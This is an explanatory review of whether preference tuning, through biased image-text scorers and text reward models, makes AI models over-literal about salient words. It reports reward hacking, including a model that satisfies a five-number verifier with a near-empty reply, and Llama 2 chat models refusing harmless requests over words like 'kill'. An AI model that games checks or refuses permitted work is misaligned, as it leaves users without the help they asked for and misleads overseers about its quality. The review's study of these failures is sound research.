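# Does preference tuning make AI models over-literal about salient words in instructions?

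## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Preference tuning is a late stage in training an AI model, in which developers collect judgements about which of the model's outputs are better, then adjust the model to produce more like those. Human raters once made most of these judgements, but automatic scorers now make many of them, often by rating how well an output matches its prompt. A scorer may give too much credit for matching the conspicuous words of an instruction, and a model tuned on its ratings may then learn to act on those words even where the person plainly meant something else.

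Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a retirement card for Dana, who has been the rock of our team". The over-literal response shows a boulder in an office with Dana's name carved into it. The intended response is a warm card for a dependable colleague, which doesn't need a rock. A scorer that checks whether the prompt's words appear in the picture can detect a boulder much more easily than dependability, so the worse card can get the higher score. The same thing can happen in text, where a chatbot's over-literal response would be a farewell poem full of geology puns.

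### Salience, intent and over-literalness

A *salient* word stands out from the rest of an instruction, whether or not it matters to the answer, because it is concrete and easy to picture ("rock"), alarming ("kill") or exact ("100 metres"). *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes how researchers asked seven language models whether the owner of a dirty car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The owner has to drive, since the car must be there to be washed. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. When the researchers masked, neutralised or contradicted the distance, every model moved towards driving. Changes to the stated goal, which determines the answer, had smaller effects and no consistent direction. The experiment also suggests that salience can be measured by changing one part of an instruction at a time and seeing how far the answer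 moves, without relying on anyone's impression of which words stand out.

*Intent* is what the person wanted to get done by giving the instruction, as a reasonable reader would infer it from the wording and the circumstances. It does not extend to whatever else the model thinks the person would like. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, tells the model to weigh "the underlying intent and context" along with the literal wording. One of its examples of a misunderstanding is an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes every file on it. The rules also limit how far a model may act on guesses. It may suggest how to patch up a quarrel with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

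A response is *over-literal* when it gives a salient word more weight than the instruction as a whole supports, and so misses the intent. This is most obvious with figures of speech, but it can also happen with literal statements. In the car-wash question, for example, the distance is accurate, but an over-literal response gives it too much weight.

### How developers tune a model

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on language model training, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006 supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor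 of Florida.

The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses, and it learns to produce responses of that form. After this stage the model behaves like an assistant, but it has only learned to imitate examples, and its training has not yet involved comparing its own answers with each other.

Preference tuning introduces the comparison, and its classic method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives the preferred response a higher score. The model under training, called the *policy*, then writes new responses. The reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.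 Each score covers the whole response, so a high score for the boulder card doesn't show whether the boulder, the lettering or the kind message earned it.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) has no separate reward model. Developers train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A bias towards salient words would then have to come mainly from the pairs, and so from the person or automatic judge that chose the preferred responses. Lambert notes that much of today's feedback comes from AI.

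Another method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, replaces the learned judge, or reward model, with a fixed, rule-based program called a *verifier*. Verma (2026), in the practical handbook *What Broke & Why*, uses "preference tuning" only for training against a learned judge and treats verifiers separately. The distinction is real, but the suspicion about salient words applies to both methods, because in both the model learns from a score that stands in for somebody's satisfaction.

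Many recipes use several of these methods in a row. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, runs supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then training against verifiers. By Lambert's rough figures, it used about a million examples in each of the first two stages and about ten thousand prompts in the last. He sees developers shifting more of their computing power to training with verifiers. If a finished model misreads "rock", any of the stages could be the cause, and only comparing the versions saved between stages can show which. Image generators are trained in a similar but simpler way. They learn from captioned pictures, and developers can then tune them to earn higher scores.

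### The scorers and what they leave out

An *image-text scorer* takes a picture and some text and returns a number for how well they match. A *text reward model* is usually a language model that developers have adapted, with the comparisons described above, to rate a response given its prompt. A *verifier* checks requirements that a program can test, such as whether a keyword appears or whether the answer contains exactly five numbers.

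Each of them measures a *proxy* for what the person wanted, meaning something that usually goes along with it. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on a proxy produces behaviour that departs from the goal the proxy was supposed to represent. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, and they give an example of the gap between proxy and goal that makes reward hacking possible. They gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, and it replied with a substantial explanation. When they added the condition that the answer contain exactly five numbers, the entire reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier gave this reply full credit, but language models acting as judges of quality gave it 2.00 out of 10, against 9.33 for the unconstrained answer.

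That reply is over-literal by any standard, but it does not by itself show reward hacking, which is a claim about how training led the model to produce it. Reward hacking also differs from *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Lambert stresses that a model which over-optimises a proxy does get better at the proxy, even though the proxy was the wrong metric from the start. A tuned image generator that puts boulders on retirement cards could still score highly on prompts it had never seen.

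### Three links that can fail separately

The hypothesis joins three claims into a chain.

The *scorer link* is the claim that the scorer gives more credit for salient words than the person who wrote the prompt would. Researchers can check this without training anything, by scoring the boulder card and the thoughtful card and seeing which scores higher.

The *policy link* is the claim that optimisation passes the scorer's bias on to the model. This may not happen even if the scorer is badly biased. If the policy never draws a boulder during training, the scorer has no boulder to reward. The penalty for drifting may also hold the policy close to its starting point, or developers may stop training early. But optimisation can also enlarge a bias that looked negligible in the scorer.

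The *transfer link* is the spread of the habit from the training prompts to other kinds of instructions. In most ordinary prompts, the salient words match the intent. For example, somebody who asks for a red bicycle wants a red bicycle. On such prompts, the score cannot distinguish a model that has learned to follow meaning from one that has learned to follow salient words, because the two behave differently only when the words and the intent differ. A model might also learn a narrow habit, so that training on word counts makes it rigid about word counts but leaves it sensible about idioms.

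An over-literal answer from a released model therefore establishes very little about the chain. For example, some models released in 2023, including Meta's Llama 2 chat models, refused harmless requests because of single words. A question about how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) could lead to a lecture about harming living beings. Lambert, who describes these refusals, says it is inaccurate to blame the training method for them, even though they resemble what the hypothesis predicts. He attributes the balance between caution and usefulness to the developers' own guidelines for the data, and adds that system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, also played a part. A scorer that accurately rewards the caution developers asked for has no bias to pass on, at least from the developers' point of view.

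### What over-literalness is easily confused with

Taking instructions literally is sometimes useful. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes a model that takes prompts literally, does not extend an instruction from one item to the next and does not infer requests that nobody made. The guide presents the benefit as precision, which suits jobs such as extracting structured data from documents. But according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a user who asks whether Claude can "suggest some changes" will sometimes get suggestions when they wanted the changes made. Many other people who ask for suggestions do want suggestions, and rewriting their files would be a misreading. A test of over-literalness therefore needs instructions whose intent is clear to reasonable readers, or it will count welcome precision as a fault.

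A model can also make similar errors because it lacks knowledge. If it has not learned the idiom "the rock of our team", it may draw a boulder, and changing the reward will not help until it learns the idiom. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes experiments that help tell the two problems apart. A model with a reason to hoard objects receives a user's request for "some" of them, and the researchers separately ask it whether the user wants one object or more than one. If the model hands over one object but predicts that the user wanted more, it has not misunderstood the request.

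Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether small open models internally represent what a user wants. He wrote messages in which someone shares their own work and wants either appreciation or criticism, then trained a simple classifier to identify that wish from the model's internal activity. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the classifier was right every time on wordings it had not seen. Yet when the user wanted appreciation, the model complied only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Three of the six models tested showed this gap between encoding the intent and acting on it. The classifier did almost as well (99%) on the two base models he examined, so the information is present before any tuning. Tuning could still affect how a model uses that information, but the base-model result concerns internal activity, not behaviour, so it cannot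 show that tuning caused the gap.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, make a broader claim based on 1,145 questions in which numbers and procedures distract from an impossible premise. They call the failure *salience bias* and argue that models often have the common sense they fail to apply, since many can state it once the distracting task is removed. The best model they tested avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions. They deliberately kept questions that made a model fail, so this figure doesn't measure how often people meet the problem in everyday use. Their follow-up test for this unused common sense also concentrated on answers in which the model had recognised the trap and complied anyway, so it is less informative about answers that never mentioned the problem.

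A response can also miss the intent because the model ignored part of the prompt. If Dana's card wishes her a happy birthday, the model hasn't given any word too much weight. Replacing the suspect word helps to tell the two failures apart. If changing "rock" to "anchor" turns the boulder into an anchor, the word is determining the picture, whereas the birthday card would stay the same. The distinction matters when researchers compare successive versions of a model, since a newer version can make more literal mistakes simply because it skips less of the prompt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while the new one took them literally, so old prompts sometimes gave unexpected results.

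Finally, over-literalness can be confused with a general loss of quality. Heavy tuning can make a model long-winded, repetitive or eager to flatter, and such a model will do worse on instructions with misleading words because it does worse on everything. If the model is over-literal, its decline should be concentrated where a salient word conflicts with the intent of the instruction. Yoon and colleagues made a comparison of this sort on released models. All the models answered well when given the request alone, and worse when the researchers added a constraint. General incompetence cannot explain that pattern, but the extra difficulty of meeting any constraint could explain part of it.

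Few studies test the whole chain. Most test one link, examining either a scorer by itself or a finished model with no untuned version for comparison. Yoon and colleagues come closer. They identified what the verifier fails to check, compared models before and after training against it, and tested the trained models on three other sets of instructions. The trained models beat their starting points in only 14 of 45 comparisons on those sets. But the study measured how well answers served the request in general, and did not isolate prompts in which a salient word suggests something other than what the person meant.

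## How image-text scorers give credit for words

The boulder card can win only if the scorer gives it the highest score, so this section starts with what each scorer computes. Some scorers compress the whole prompt into one list of numbers, some ask another model questions about the picture, and some only detect objects. Each method loses a different part of the prompt, and the older methods lose a lot.

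### One vector for the picture, one for the prompt

*CLIPScore*, which dates from 2021, relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI. One network turns a picture into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned pictures, so that a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from other captions'. CLIPScore measures how closely the two directions agree:

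CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos θ, 0)

Here θ is the angle between the picture's embedding and the prompt's. The constant only stretches the scale.

The scorer reduces the prompt to a single direction before comparing it with the image. CLIP's training also put little pressure on the networks to preserve word order. They can pick out the caption for a photo of a dog chasing a cat from a large batch of unrelated captions just by detecting a dog and a cat, because the batch will hardly ever contain a caption with the roles reversed. An encoder can therefore do well as a *bag of words*, with an embedding that records which concepts occur in a sentence but not who does what to whom. In *GenAI-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) apply this term to CLIPScore and urge researchers to stop relying on the metric.

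Image-text scorers can prefer a caption that gets a colour wrong. *Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation* (Miyamoto, Morita and Zhou, 2024) compares two captions for each of six pictures, one correct and one with a single wrong colour word. CLIPScore rated the wrong caption higher all six times. For a picture of a bird with red wings and a yellow bill, the caption that made the bill red scored 0.742, against 0.729 for the correct one. A bag-of-words scorer would behave like this, because the picture contains plenty of red and nothing in the embedding ties the colour to the wings. The researchers picked the six examples as illustrations, so the results don't show how often the error happens.

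### Scorers trained on people's choices

*PickScore* and *HPSv2* start from a larger version of CLIP and are trained further on people's choices between pictures. *ImageReward* starts from BLIP, another image-text model, adds an output layer, and is trained further on human rankings. Researchers have used all three as training rewards and as evaluation metrics.

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) point out in *NegT2IBench* that such a model predicts which picture a person will prefer, not whether the picture satisfies the prompt. An attractive picture can therefore score well despite missing a detail. The extra training also can't teach word order unless the raters saw pictures that differed in how well they followed it, and Li and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained few such cases.

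The top-scoring picture can even lack an object that the prompt asks for. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) generated several pictures for each prompt and kept the one with the highest ImageReward. In their examples, the selected pictures lacked a requested blue cellphone, a mouse and a wooden knife. Perhaps none of the candidates contained those objects, in which case no better picture was available.

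### Two captions made of the same words

Researchers test for bag-of-words behaviour with *Winoground*, a collection of 400 groups of two pictures and two captions. The captions in each group contain the same words in a different order, and each caption fits only one of the pictures. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, gives the example of "the dog chasing the cat" and "the cat chasing the dog".

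A perfect bag of words would give both captions the same embedding, and therefore the same score for any given picture. Real encoders keep a little of the order. Suppose one of them produced these scores, which are invented for the example:

| | "the dog chasing the cat" | "the cat chasing the dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A (the dog chases the cat) | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Picture B (the cat chases the dog) | 0.27 | 0.28 |

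For each picture, the correct caption gets the higher score. But picture A scores higher than picture B with both captions, perhaps because its animals are larger and clearer. Someone who asked for "the cat chasing the dog" and kept the higher-scoring picture would get the dog chasing the cat.

The *group score* counts a group as correct only if both right pairings outscore both wrong ones. The invented group fails because one right pairing scores 0.28 and a wrong one scores 0.29. A scorer that assigned numbers at random would pass 16.7% of groups, because the right pairings take the top two places in four of the 24 possible orders of the four scores. People pass an estimated 85.5% of groups.

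Li and colleagues report group scores of 7.8 for CLIPScore, 6.8 for PickScore, 12.8 for ImageReward and 4.0 for HPSv2. All four are below chance, and training on human preferences helped only ImageReward.

A scorer can fall below chance by ignoring word order, without having learned the relations backwards. Its score for a pairing is then roughly one amount for the picture plus one amount for the caption. The two right pairings therefore have the same total as the two wrong ones, so they can't each outscore both wrong pairings, and the group score is zero. Random scores sometimes meet that condition, so chance is above zero.

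Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score is too strict. They instead compare the total score of the right pairings with that of the wrong ones. The invented group passes because its right pairings add up to 0.59 and its wrong ones to 0.56. Chance under this rule is 50%, and SigLIP-B16, a newer relative of CLIP, rises from 10.25 to 67. The embeddings evidently keep some information about word order.

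That is a better defense of the models in general than of their use as rewards. When developers train an image generator on a scorer, the scorer rates several pictures for one prompt, with no reversed caption to cancel out picture A's general advantage. The reward depends on which picture scores higher for a fixed caption, and CLIP-style models do worst on that comparison. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports the two halves of the test separately. CLIP found the right caption for both pictures in 31.25% of groups, but the right picture for both captions in only 11%. Random scoring would get 25% on either half. SigLIP 2-Giant, a much larger and newer model, scored 17% on choosing pictures, the half that matters for rewards.

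### Scorers that ask questions

In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, a visual question-answering model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. Miyamoto and colleagues built a simple scorer of this type, in which ChatGPT wrote short yes/no questions and every "yes" raised the score. On the six pictures that misled CLIPScore, the scorer gave the correct captions 1.00 and the wrong ones between 0.50 and 0.75. *DSG*, a refinement of TIFA, makes some questions depend on others, so a picture with no cup can't earn credit for the cup's colour.

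The question writer can also introduce literalness. If it turns the retirement prompt into "Is there a rock?", the boulder card passes and the thoughtful card fails, no matter how accurate the answering model is.

*VQAScore* (2024) skips the breaking-up. It puts a single question to the answering model, of the form "Does this figure show '[the prompt]'?", and takes the probability of the answer "yes":

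VQAScore = P("yes" | picture, question)

If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. The answering model processes the picture and the sentence together, so the words can affect how it handles the picture before it produces a score. Li and colleagues got a Winoground group score of 46.0 this way with CLIP-FlanT5, a model built for the purpose, and 29.8 with the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. DSG, which also asks questions, scored only 15.5, so asking questions is not enough by itself. The strength of the answering model matters more. Zhu and colleagues report 69.75 for GPT-4.1, using the ordinary group score and without their adjustment.

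Scorers that did better on Winoground were also better at selecting pictures. Li and colleagues had DALL-E 3 draw nine pictures for each prompt, kept the one each scorer ranked highest and asked people to rate it from 1 to 5. On prompts that involved counting, comparison or logic, VQAScore's picks averaged 4.05, PickScore's 3.81 and CLIPScore's 3.73. A random pick averaged 3.77, and the pictures people rated highest averaged 4.46.

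The evidence for question-based scorers is more mixed outside these tests. Saxon and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that TIFA, DSG and two similar scorers did not significantly outperform simple measures such as CLIPScore, especially on a hard set of naturally occurring errors from image generators.

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 12 metrics with human ratings of 2,400 generated pictures in eight categories. No metric was best in every category. VQAScore agreed best with people on two-dimensional layout and on complex prompts, where its rank correlation with their ratings was 0.638 (1 would mean the same order). TIFA was best on counting, ImageReward on shape and texture, and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, on actions and other non-spatial relations. CLIPScore was not best in any category.

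Scorers that fail Winoground do well here. The pictures came from older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which often omit requested objects, and a scorer that registers only whether objects are present can rank such pictures quite well. A scorer that treats the prompt as a bag of words can also handle "a man holding a guitar", one of the benchmark's examples of a non-spatial relation, because the words have only one plausible arrangement. As with the request for a red bicycle, good results on such prompts can't show that a scorer registers more than the words.

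Recent scorers again use small questions, but with stronger models to answer them. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose *Soft-TIFA*, which combines a model's judgements on the elementary parts of a prompt. They found that it matched human judgement better than VQAScore's single question. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on improving image generators, describes current practice, in which Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answers the questions and a second model from another developer answers them too as a check.

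### Scorers that detect objects

An object detector finds things in a picture, draws a box or outline around each one and gives it a confidence score. The detector Grounding DINO takes a phrase such as "a grey rock" and returns the matching boxes. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) builds a scorer around a detector called Mask2Former. The scorer takes the picture and a structured list of what the prompt requires, applies fixed rules to check the objects and their number, colours and positions, and returns a pass or a fail.

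A detector gives credit for presence in the purest form, since it never processes the sentence. Any of the sentence's meaning that affects the score has to come from the list and the rules. If the list for Dana's card includes a rock, a boulder in the image counts as a match.

GenEval's best-documented fault, however, is giving too little credit. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generators, includes an audit of 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct. Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift*, in which a fixed judge becomes less accurate as generators change. The audit covered only failed pictures, so it can't show how often GenEval passes pictures it should reject.

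### The word "not"

Negation is a clean test of whether a scorer rewards an image merely for showing something the prompt mentions. The word "red" is conspicuous in "a non-red cup", but the person asking does not want to see red. A scorer that responds to the word alone will favour a picture of a red cup.

Elfatairy and colleagues had three annotators label each of 600 generated pictures. They used Kendall's τ to compare the scorers' rankings with the annotators'. Here τ is 100 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they tend to be opposite. The table gives τ for prompts with a single positive statement ("a red cup") and for those with a single negated one. In both cases the scorer received the whole prompt.

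| Scorer | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 38.5 | −1.3 |
| PickScore | 49.1 | −1.9 |
| ImageReward | 20.5 | −11.1 |
| HPSv2 | 38.3 | 20.7 |
| VQAScore | 36.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.4 | 57.0 |

Each figure is based on only 90 pictures, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way, so small differences between scorers mean little. The shared pattern is more reliable, since every similarity and preference scorer in the study did worse once the prompt contained a negation, and for most of them the ranking became useless. NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically on negated captions, fell from 29.4 to 2.9.

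Prompts from professional designers lead to a similar result. Li and colleagues measured how often scorers agreed with people about which of two items was the better match. On prompts with a negation, CLIPScore, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 agreed with people 44% to 48% of the time. VQAScore reached 58.3% using CLIP-FlanT5 and 64.0% using GPT-4o.

The larger models have not fully solved the problem, because their answers depend on how the question is worded. Elfatairy and colleagues tested two wordings for each requirement. If a prompt demanded a non-wooden bench, they asked either "is the bench wooden?", where "no" meant the picture met the requirement, or "is the bench non-wooden?", where "yes" did. With the first wording, Qwen3-VL-8B caught 84.0% of the violated negations. With the second, it caught only 36.4% and approved the rest. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the opposite error with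 the second wording, rejecting nearly every picture. So some of the weakness is confusion rather than a bias towards the named thing.

A developer can therefore avoid the problem by asking only positive questions and having a program reverse the answers. Elfatairy and colleagues' scorer takes a similar approach, using a detector. It first checks that every named object is present, so that a generator can't get credit for "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Then it measures the material, colour or position, and fixed rules decide whether the forbidden property is absent. Its verdicts agreed with the annotators' majority about as well as the best large model's did. But its prompts come from templates, each with a list of what must and must not be true of the image. For an ordinary prompt, a person or another model has to work out that list first, and may misread the prompt.

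### Idioms and the pull of the literal picture

Word order and negation are still matters of literal meaning. He (2026), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, comes closer to the boulder card, with 100 English noun compounds such as "night owl" and "eye candy". Each has a picture of the literal reading (an owl at night) and one of the idiomatic reading (a person who stays up late). He gave eight vision-language models the bare phrase and measured

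literal bias = score of the literal picture − score of the idiomatic picture.

For SigLIP 2 and two other CLIP-style models, the score was the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, as in CLIPScore before scaling. For three open multimodal models, it was the probability of "yes" relative to "no", much as in VQAScore. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reported their own confidence. All eight models had a positive median bias, so they typically scored the literal picture higher than the idiomatic one. For example, InternVL3, an open model, gave the literal picture of "night owl" 0.92 and the idiomatic one 0.55.

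He then had an image model redraw the pictures as flat, simple icons, and three annotators checked that the meaning had survived. The bias shrank for every model: from 0.241 to 0.162 for SigLIP 2, from 0.131 to 0.072 for InternVL3 and from 0.058 to 0.014 for GPT-5. These figures can't be compared between types of model, because differences in cosine and in stated confidence are on different scales. He attributes the improvement to the loss of rich detail, which he thinks draws a model towards the literal objects. But the icons also changed the style and composition, and He accepts that familiarity with that style could account for part of the improvement.

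A more serious reservation is that the models saw the phrases without context. "Night owl" on its own could mean the bird, so a scorer that favours the bird has not necessarily misread anyone's intent. He therefore ran a second test in which a short description said whether the phrase was meant literally or idiomatically, and the model had to pick the matching picture from five. With the detailed pictures, the CLIP-style models were right 42.3% of the time, the open multimodal models 61.8% and the two proprietary ones 78.5%. With icons, the figures rose to 58.7%, 74.2% and 91.3%.

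Neither test matches Dana's card, where the prompt uses the word "rock" without a definition and only the rest of the sentence shows what it means. The bare-phrase test includes the salient word but no context, and the second test gives the model the meaning outright.

### How far the scorer link holds

There is good evidence that CLIPScore, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 give credit for the concepts a prompt names but largely miss meaning that depends on word order or negation, although HPSv2 did somewhat better on negation. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* still reports PickScore among its measures in 2026. Scorers built on large multimodal models handle both word order and negation much better. With these scorers, much depends on how a developer words the questions they are given and on who or what writes those questions.

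There is less evidence about figurative language, partly because of how researchers build their benchmarks. Li and colleagues told the designers who wrote their prompts to avoid subjective phrases, such as one that calls a butterfly's wings "a natural symbol of rebirth and renewal", because people interpret them differently. That was sensible for a test of accuracy, but it removed the prompts in which a word is not meant to be drawn. VQAScore's good agreement with people is therefore little evidence of how well it scores such prompts.

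Even a scorer that interpreted the prompt accurately would leave part of the card's quality unmeasured. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI-generated designs with award-winning ones, points out that several designs can satisfy the same brief but differ greatly in their ideas, and that checking for the requested content can't determine which works better. Two cards with Dana's name and a retirement message would pass the same checks, even if only one conveyed any warmth.

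## What text reward models attend to

CLIPScore turns the prompt into a single embedding before comparing it with the image. A text reward model processes the prompt and response together in one network, so the whole sentence about Dana can affect how it processes each line of her farewell poem. This design lets the model account for word order, negation and figures of speech, but the usual training doesn't require it to use the prompt at all.

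### From two texts to one number

The network receives the prompt x and the response y as one sequence and computes a *representation* of each token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. An ordinary language model would use the last token's representation to predict the next token. A reward model passes it to a *linear head*, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

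r(x, y) = w · h

Here h is the last token's representation and w is the list of weights. Anything the network computes about Dana or rocks affects the score only if it reaches h.

For training, the *Bradley-Terry* model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, converts the gap between two responses' scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

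The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response people chose. If both responses get the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher, which raises the probability to 0.95.

Training uses only the gap between two responses' scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that a given pair of responses usually appears in the data with only one prompt. If longer answers tend to win, the model can therefore reduce its loss by learning to favor length without using the prompt.

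### Attention and masking

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, uses *attention* to draw on other tokens when it computes the representation of one. Its *attention heads* each assign weights to those tokens, and researchers often plot the weights to see what a model is using. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) plots them for a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It divides each prompt and response into ten equal stages. Attention built up fairly steadily across the stages when the model ranked a pair of responses correctly, but jumped in the late stages when it ranked them wrongly.

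He then hid the stages one after another, starting from the front, so the prompt disappeared first. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the sequence was hidden, then dropped sharply. The end of a response was therefore often enough to pick the winner in this dataset, which is plausible if many of the losing responses are rude or evasive throughout. The result doesn't show that the model ignores the prompt when it is present.

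Zang blames the one-way attention of language models, in which a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. That explanation is incomplete, because the last token, which supplies the score, can draw on the entire prompt. One-way attention does, however, prevent the model from revising its representation of the prompt based on the response.

The attention plots are weaker evidence than the masking test. An attention head can give a token a large weight and still pass on little that affects the output. By the later layers, a token's representation also contains information from earlier tokens, so heavy attention to the end of a response may partly be an indirect use of the prompt.

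Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, checked attention against *ablation*, which removes tokens and measures how much the output changes. They studied models that generate text, not reward models. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One of its attention heads attended to the three field-goal distances, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. The average over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

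Their solution was to learn how far to trust each head:

influence of a token = sum over heads of (learned coefficient × attention weight)

They fitted the coefficients to the measured effects of 32 random ablations for each of 2,000 examples. With these coefficients, they could predict the effects of new ablations about as well as methods that run dozens of ablations for every example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averages of attention did poorly. So attention contains information about influence, but researchers need ablations to find out which heads carry it. Zang plots average attention without such a check.

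### Interaction distillation

Zang's remedy trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a different kind of network. The teacher is DeBERTa, a smaller model whose tokens can attend in both directions, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It processes the preferred and rejected sequences side by side. During training, Zang computes what the reward model's attention would look like without the one-way restriction, both within each sequence and between the two, and adds a penalty for differing from the teacher:

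total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + η × difference between the attention maps

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty. Training takes about 5% more time per batch, but the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

Zang then tuned language models against the new reward model and against a standard one, and had GPT-4o compare their answers. On helpfulness, the model tuned against the new reward model won 37% of comparisons, lost 24% and tied 39%. Excluding ties, it won 61% on helpfulness, 66% on harmlessness and 62% on summaries. The new reward model also averaged 68.1% accuracy on two benchmarks of unfamiliar preference pairs, compared with 64.8% for the standard one. Most of the benefit in the tuning tests came from imitating attention within each sequence, which contains both the prompt and the response.

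These gains are moderate, and they don't prove that misplaced attention caused the original errors, since an extra training signal can help for other reasons. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) note in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* that language-understanding models often use word overlap between two texts as a shortcut. A teacher model that uses this shortcut could make a reward model use the prompt more but also make it more literal, a risk that Zang did not test.

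### Swapping the prompt

Replacing the prompt tests more directly whether a reward model uses it. Mao and colleagues recalculated the gap between the scores of the two responses in a training pair, using prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. If the prompt decided which response was better, the gap should shrink towards zero. For QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results, the gaps stayed centred on their original values in both datasets tested.

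A newer experiment seems to contradict this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored each response under its own prompt and under four random wrong ones. In six open reward models, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations.

Both results can be true of the same model, as these invented scores show:

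| | Response A | Response B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own prompt | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| A random prompt | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.4 |

Pairing the responses with the wrong prompt lowers each one's score by more than three points, so the reward model clearly detects the mismatch. But both scores fall by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changes. The model may check whether a response fits the prompt, then rank the relevant ones mostly by qualities they would have under any prompt. Tuning depends on that ranking because it compares the policy's responses to the same prompt, and most of those are on topic.

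Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also had a language model reword each prompt without changing the task. Differences between rewordings accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores. If repeating the prompt's exact words raised scores a lot, rewording should have had a larger effect, although some of the rewordings probably kept the most conspicuous words. Still, 5% of the variation corresponds to shifts of about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to reverse a close decision.

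A reward model can also largely ignore an explicit instruction in the prompt. Mao and colleagues took pairs of responses, added an instruction to the prompt to answer at the greatest or least possible length, and reversed the preference to match. They mixed these examples with ordinary ones and trained a small reward model with one billion parameters. The model learned a preference based largely on the responses alone, when it should have learned to change its preference if the instruction was present. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the added examples.

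Their remedy splits each gap into a *prompt-free* part and a *prompt-related* part. The prompt-free part is defined so that subtracting it makes the model give each response an even chance of winning, averaged over suitable prompts. Training then concentrates on pairs where this part is small. In the experiment with added instructions, accuracy recovered to 51.6%. With ordinary preference data and larger models, it rose from 72% to 82% for a Llama 3 reward model and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral.

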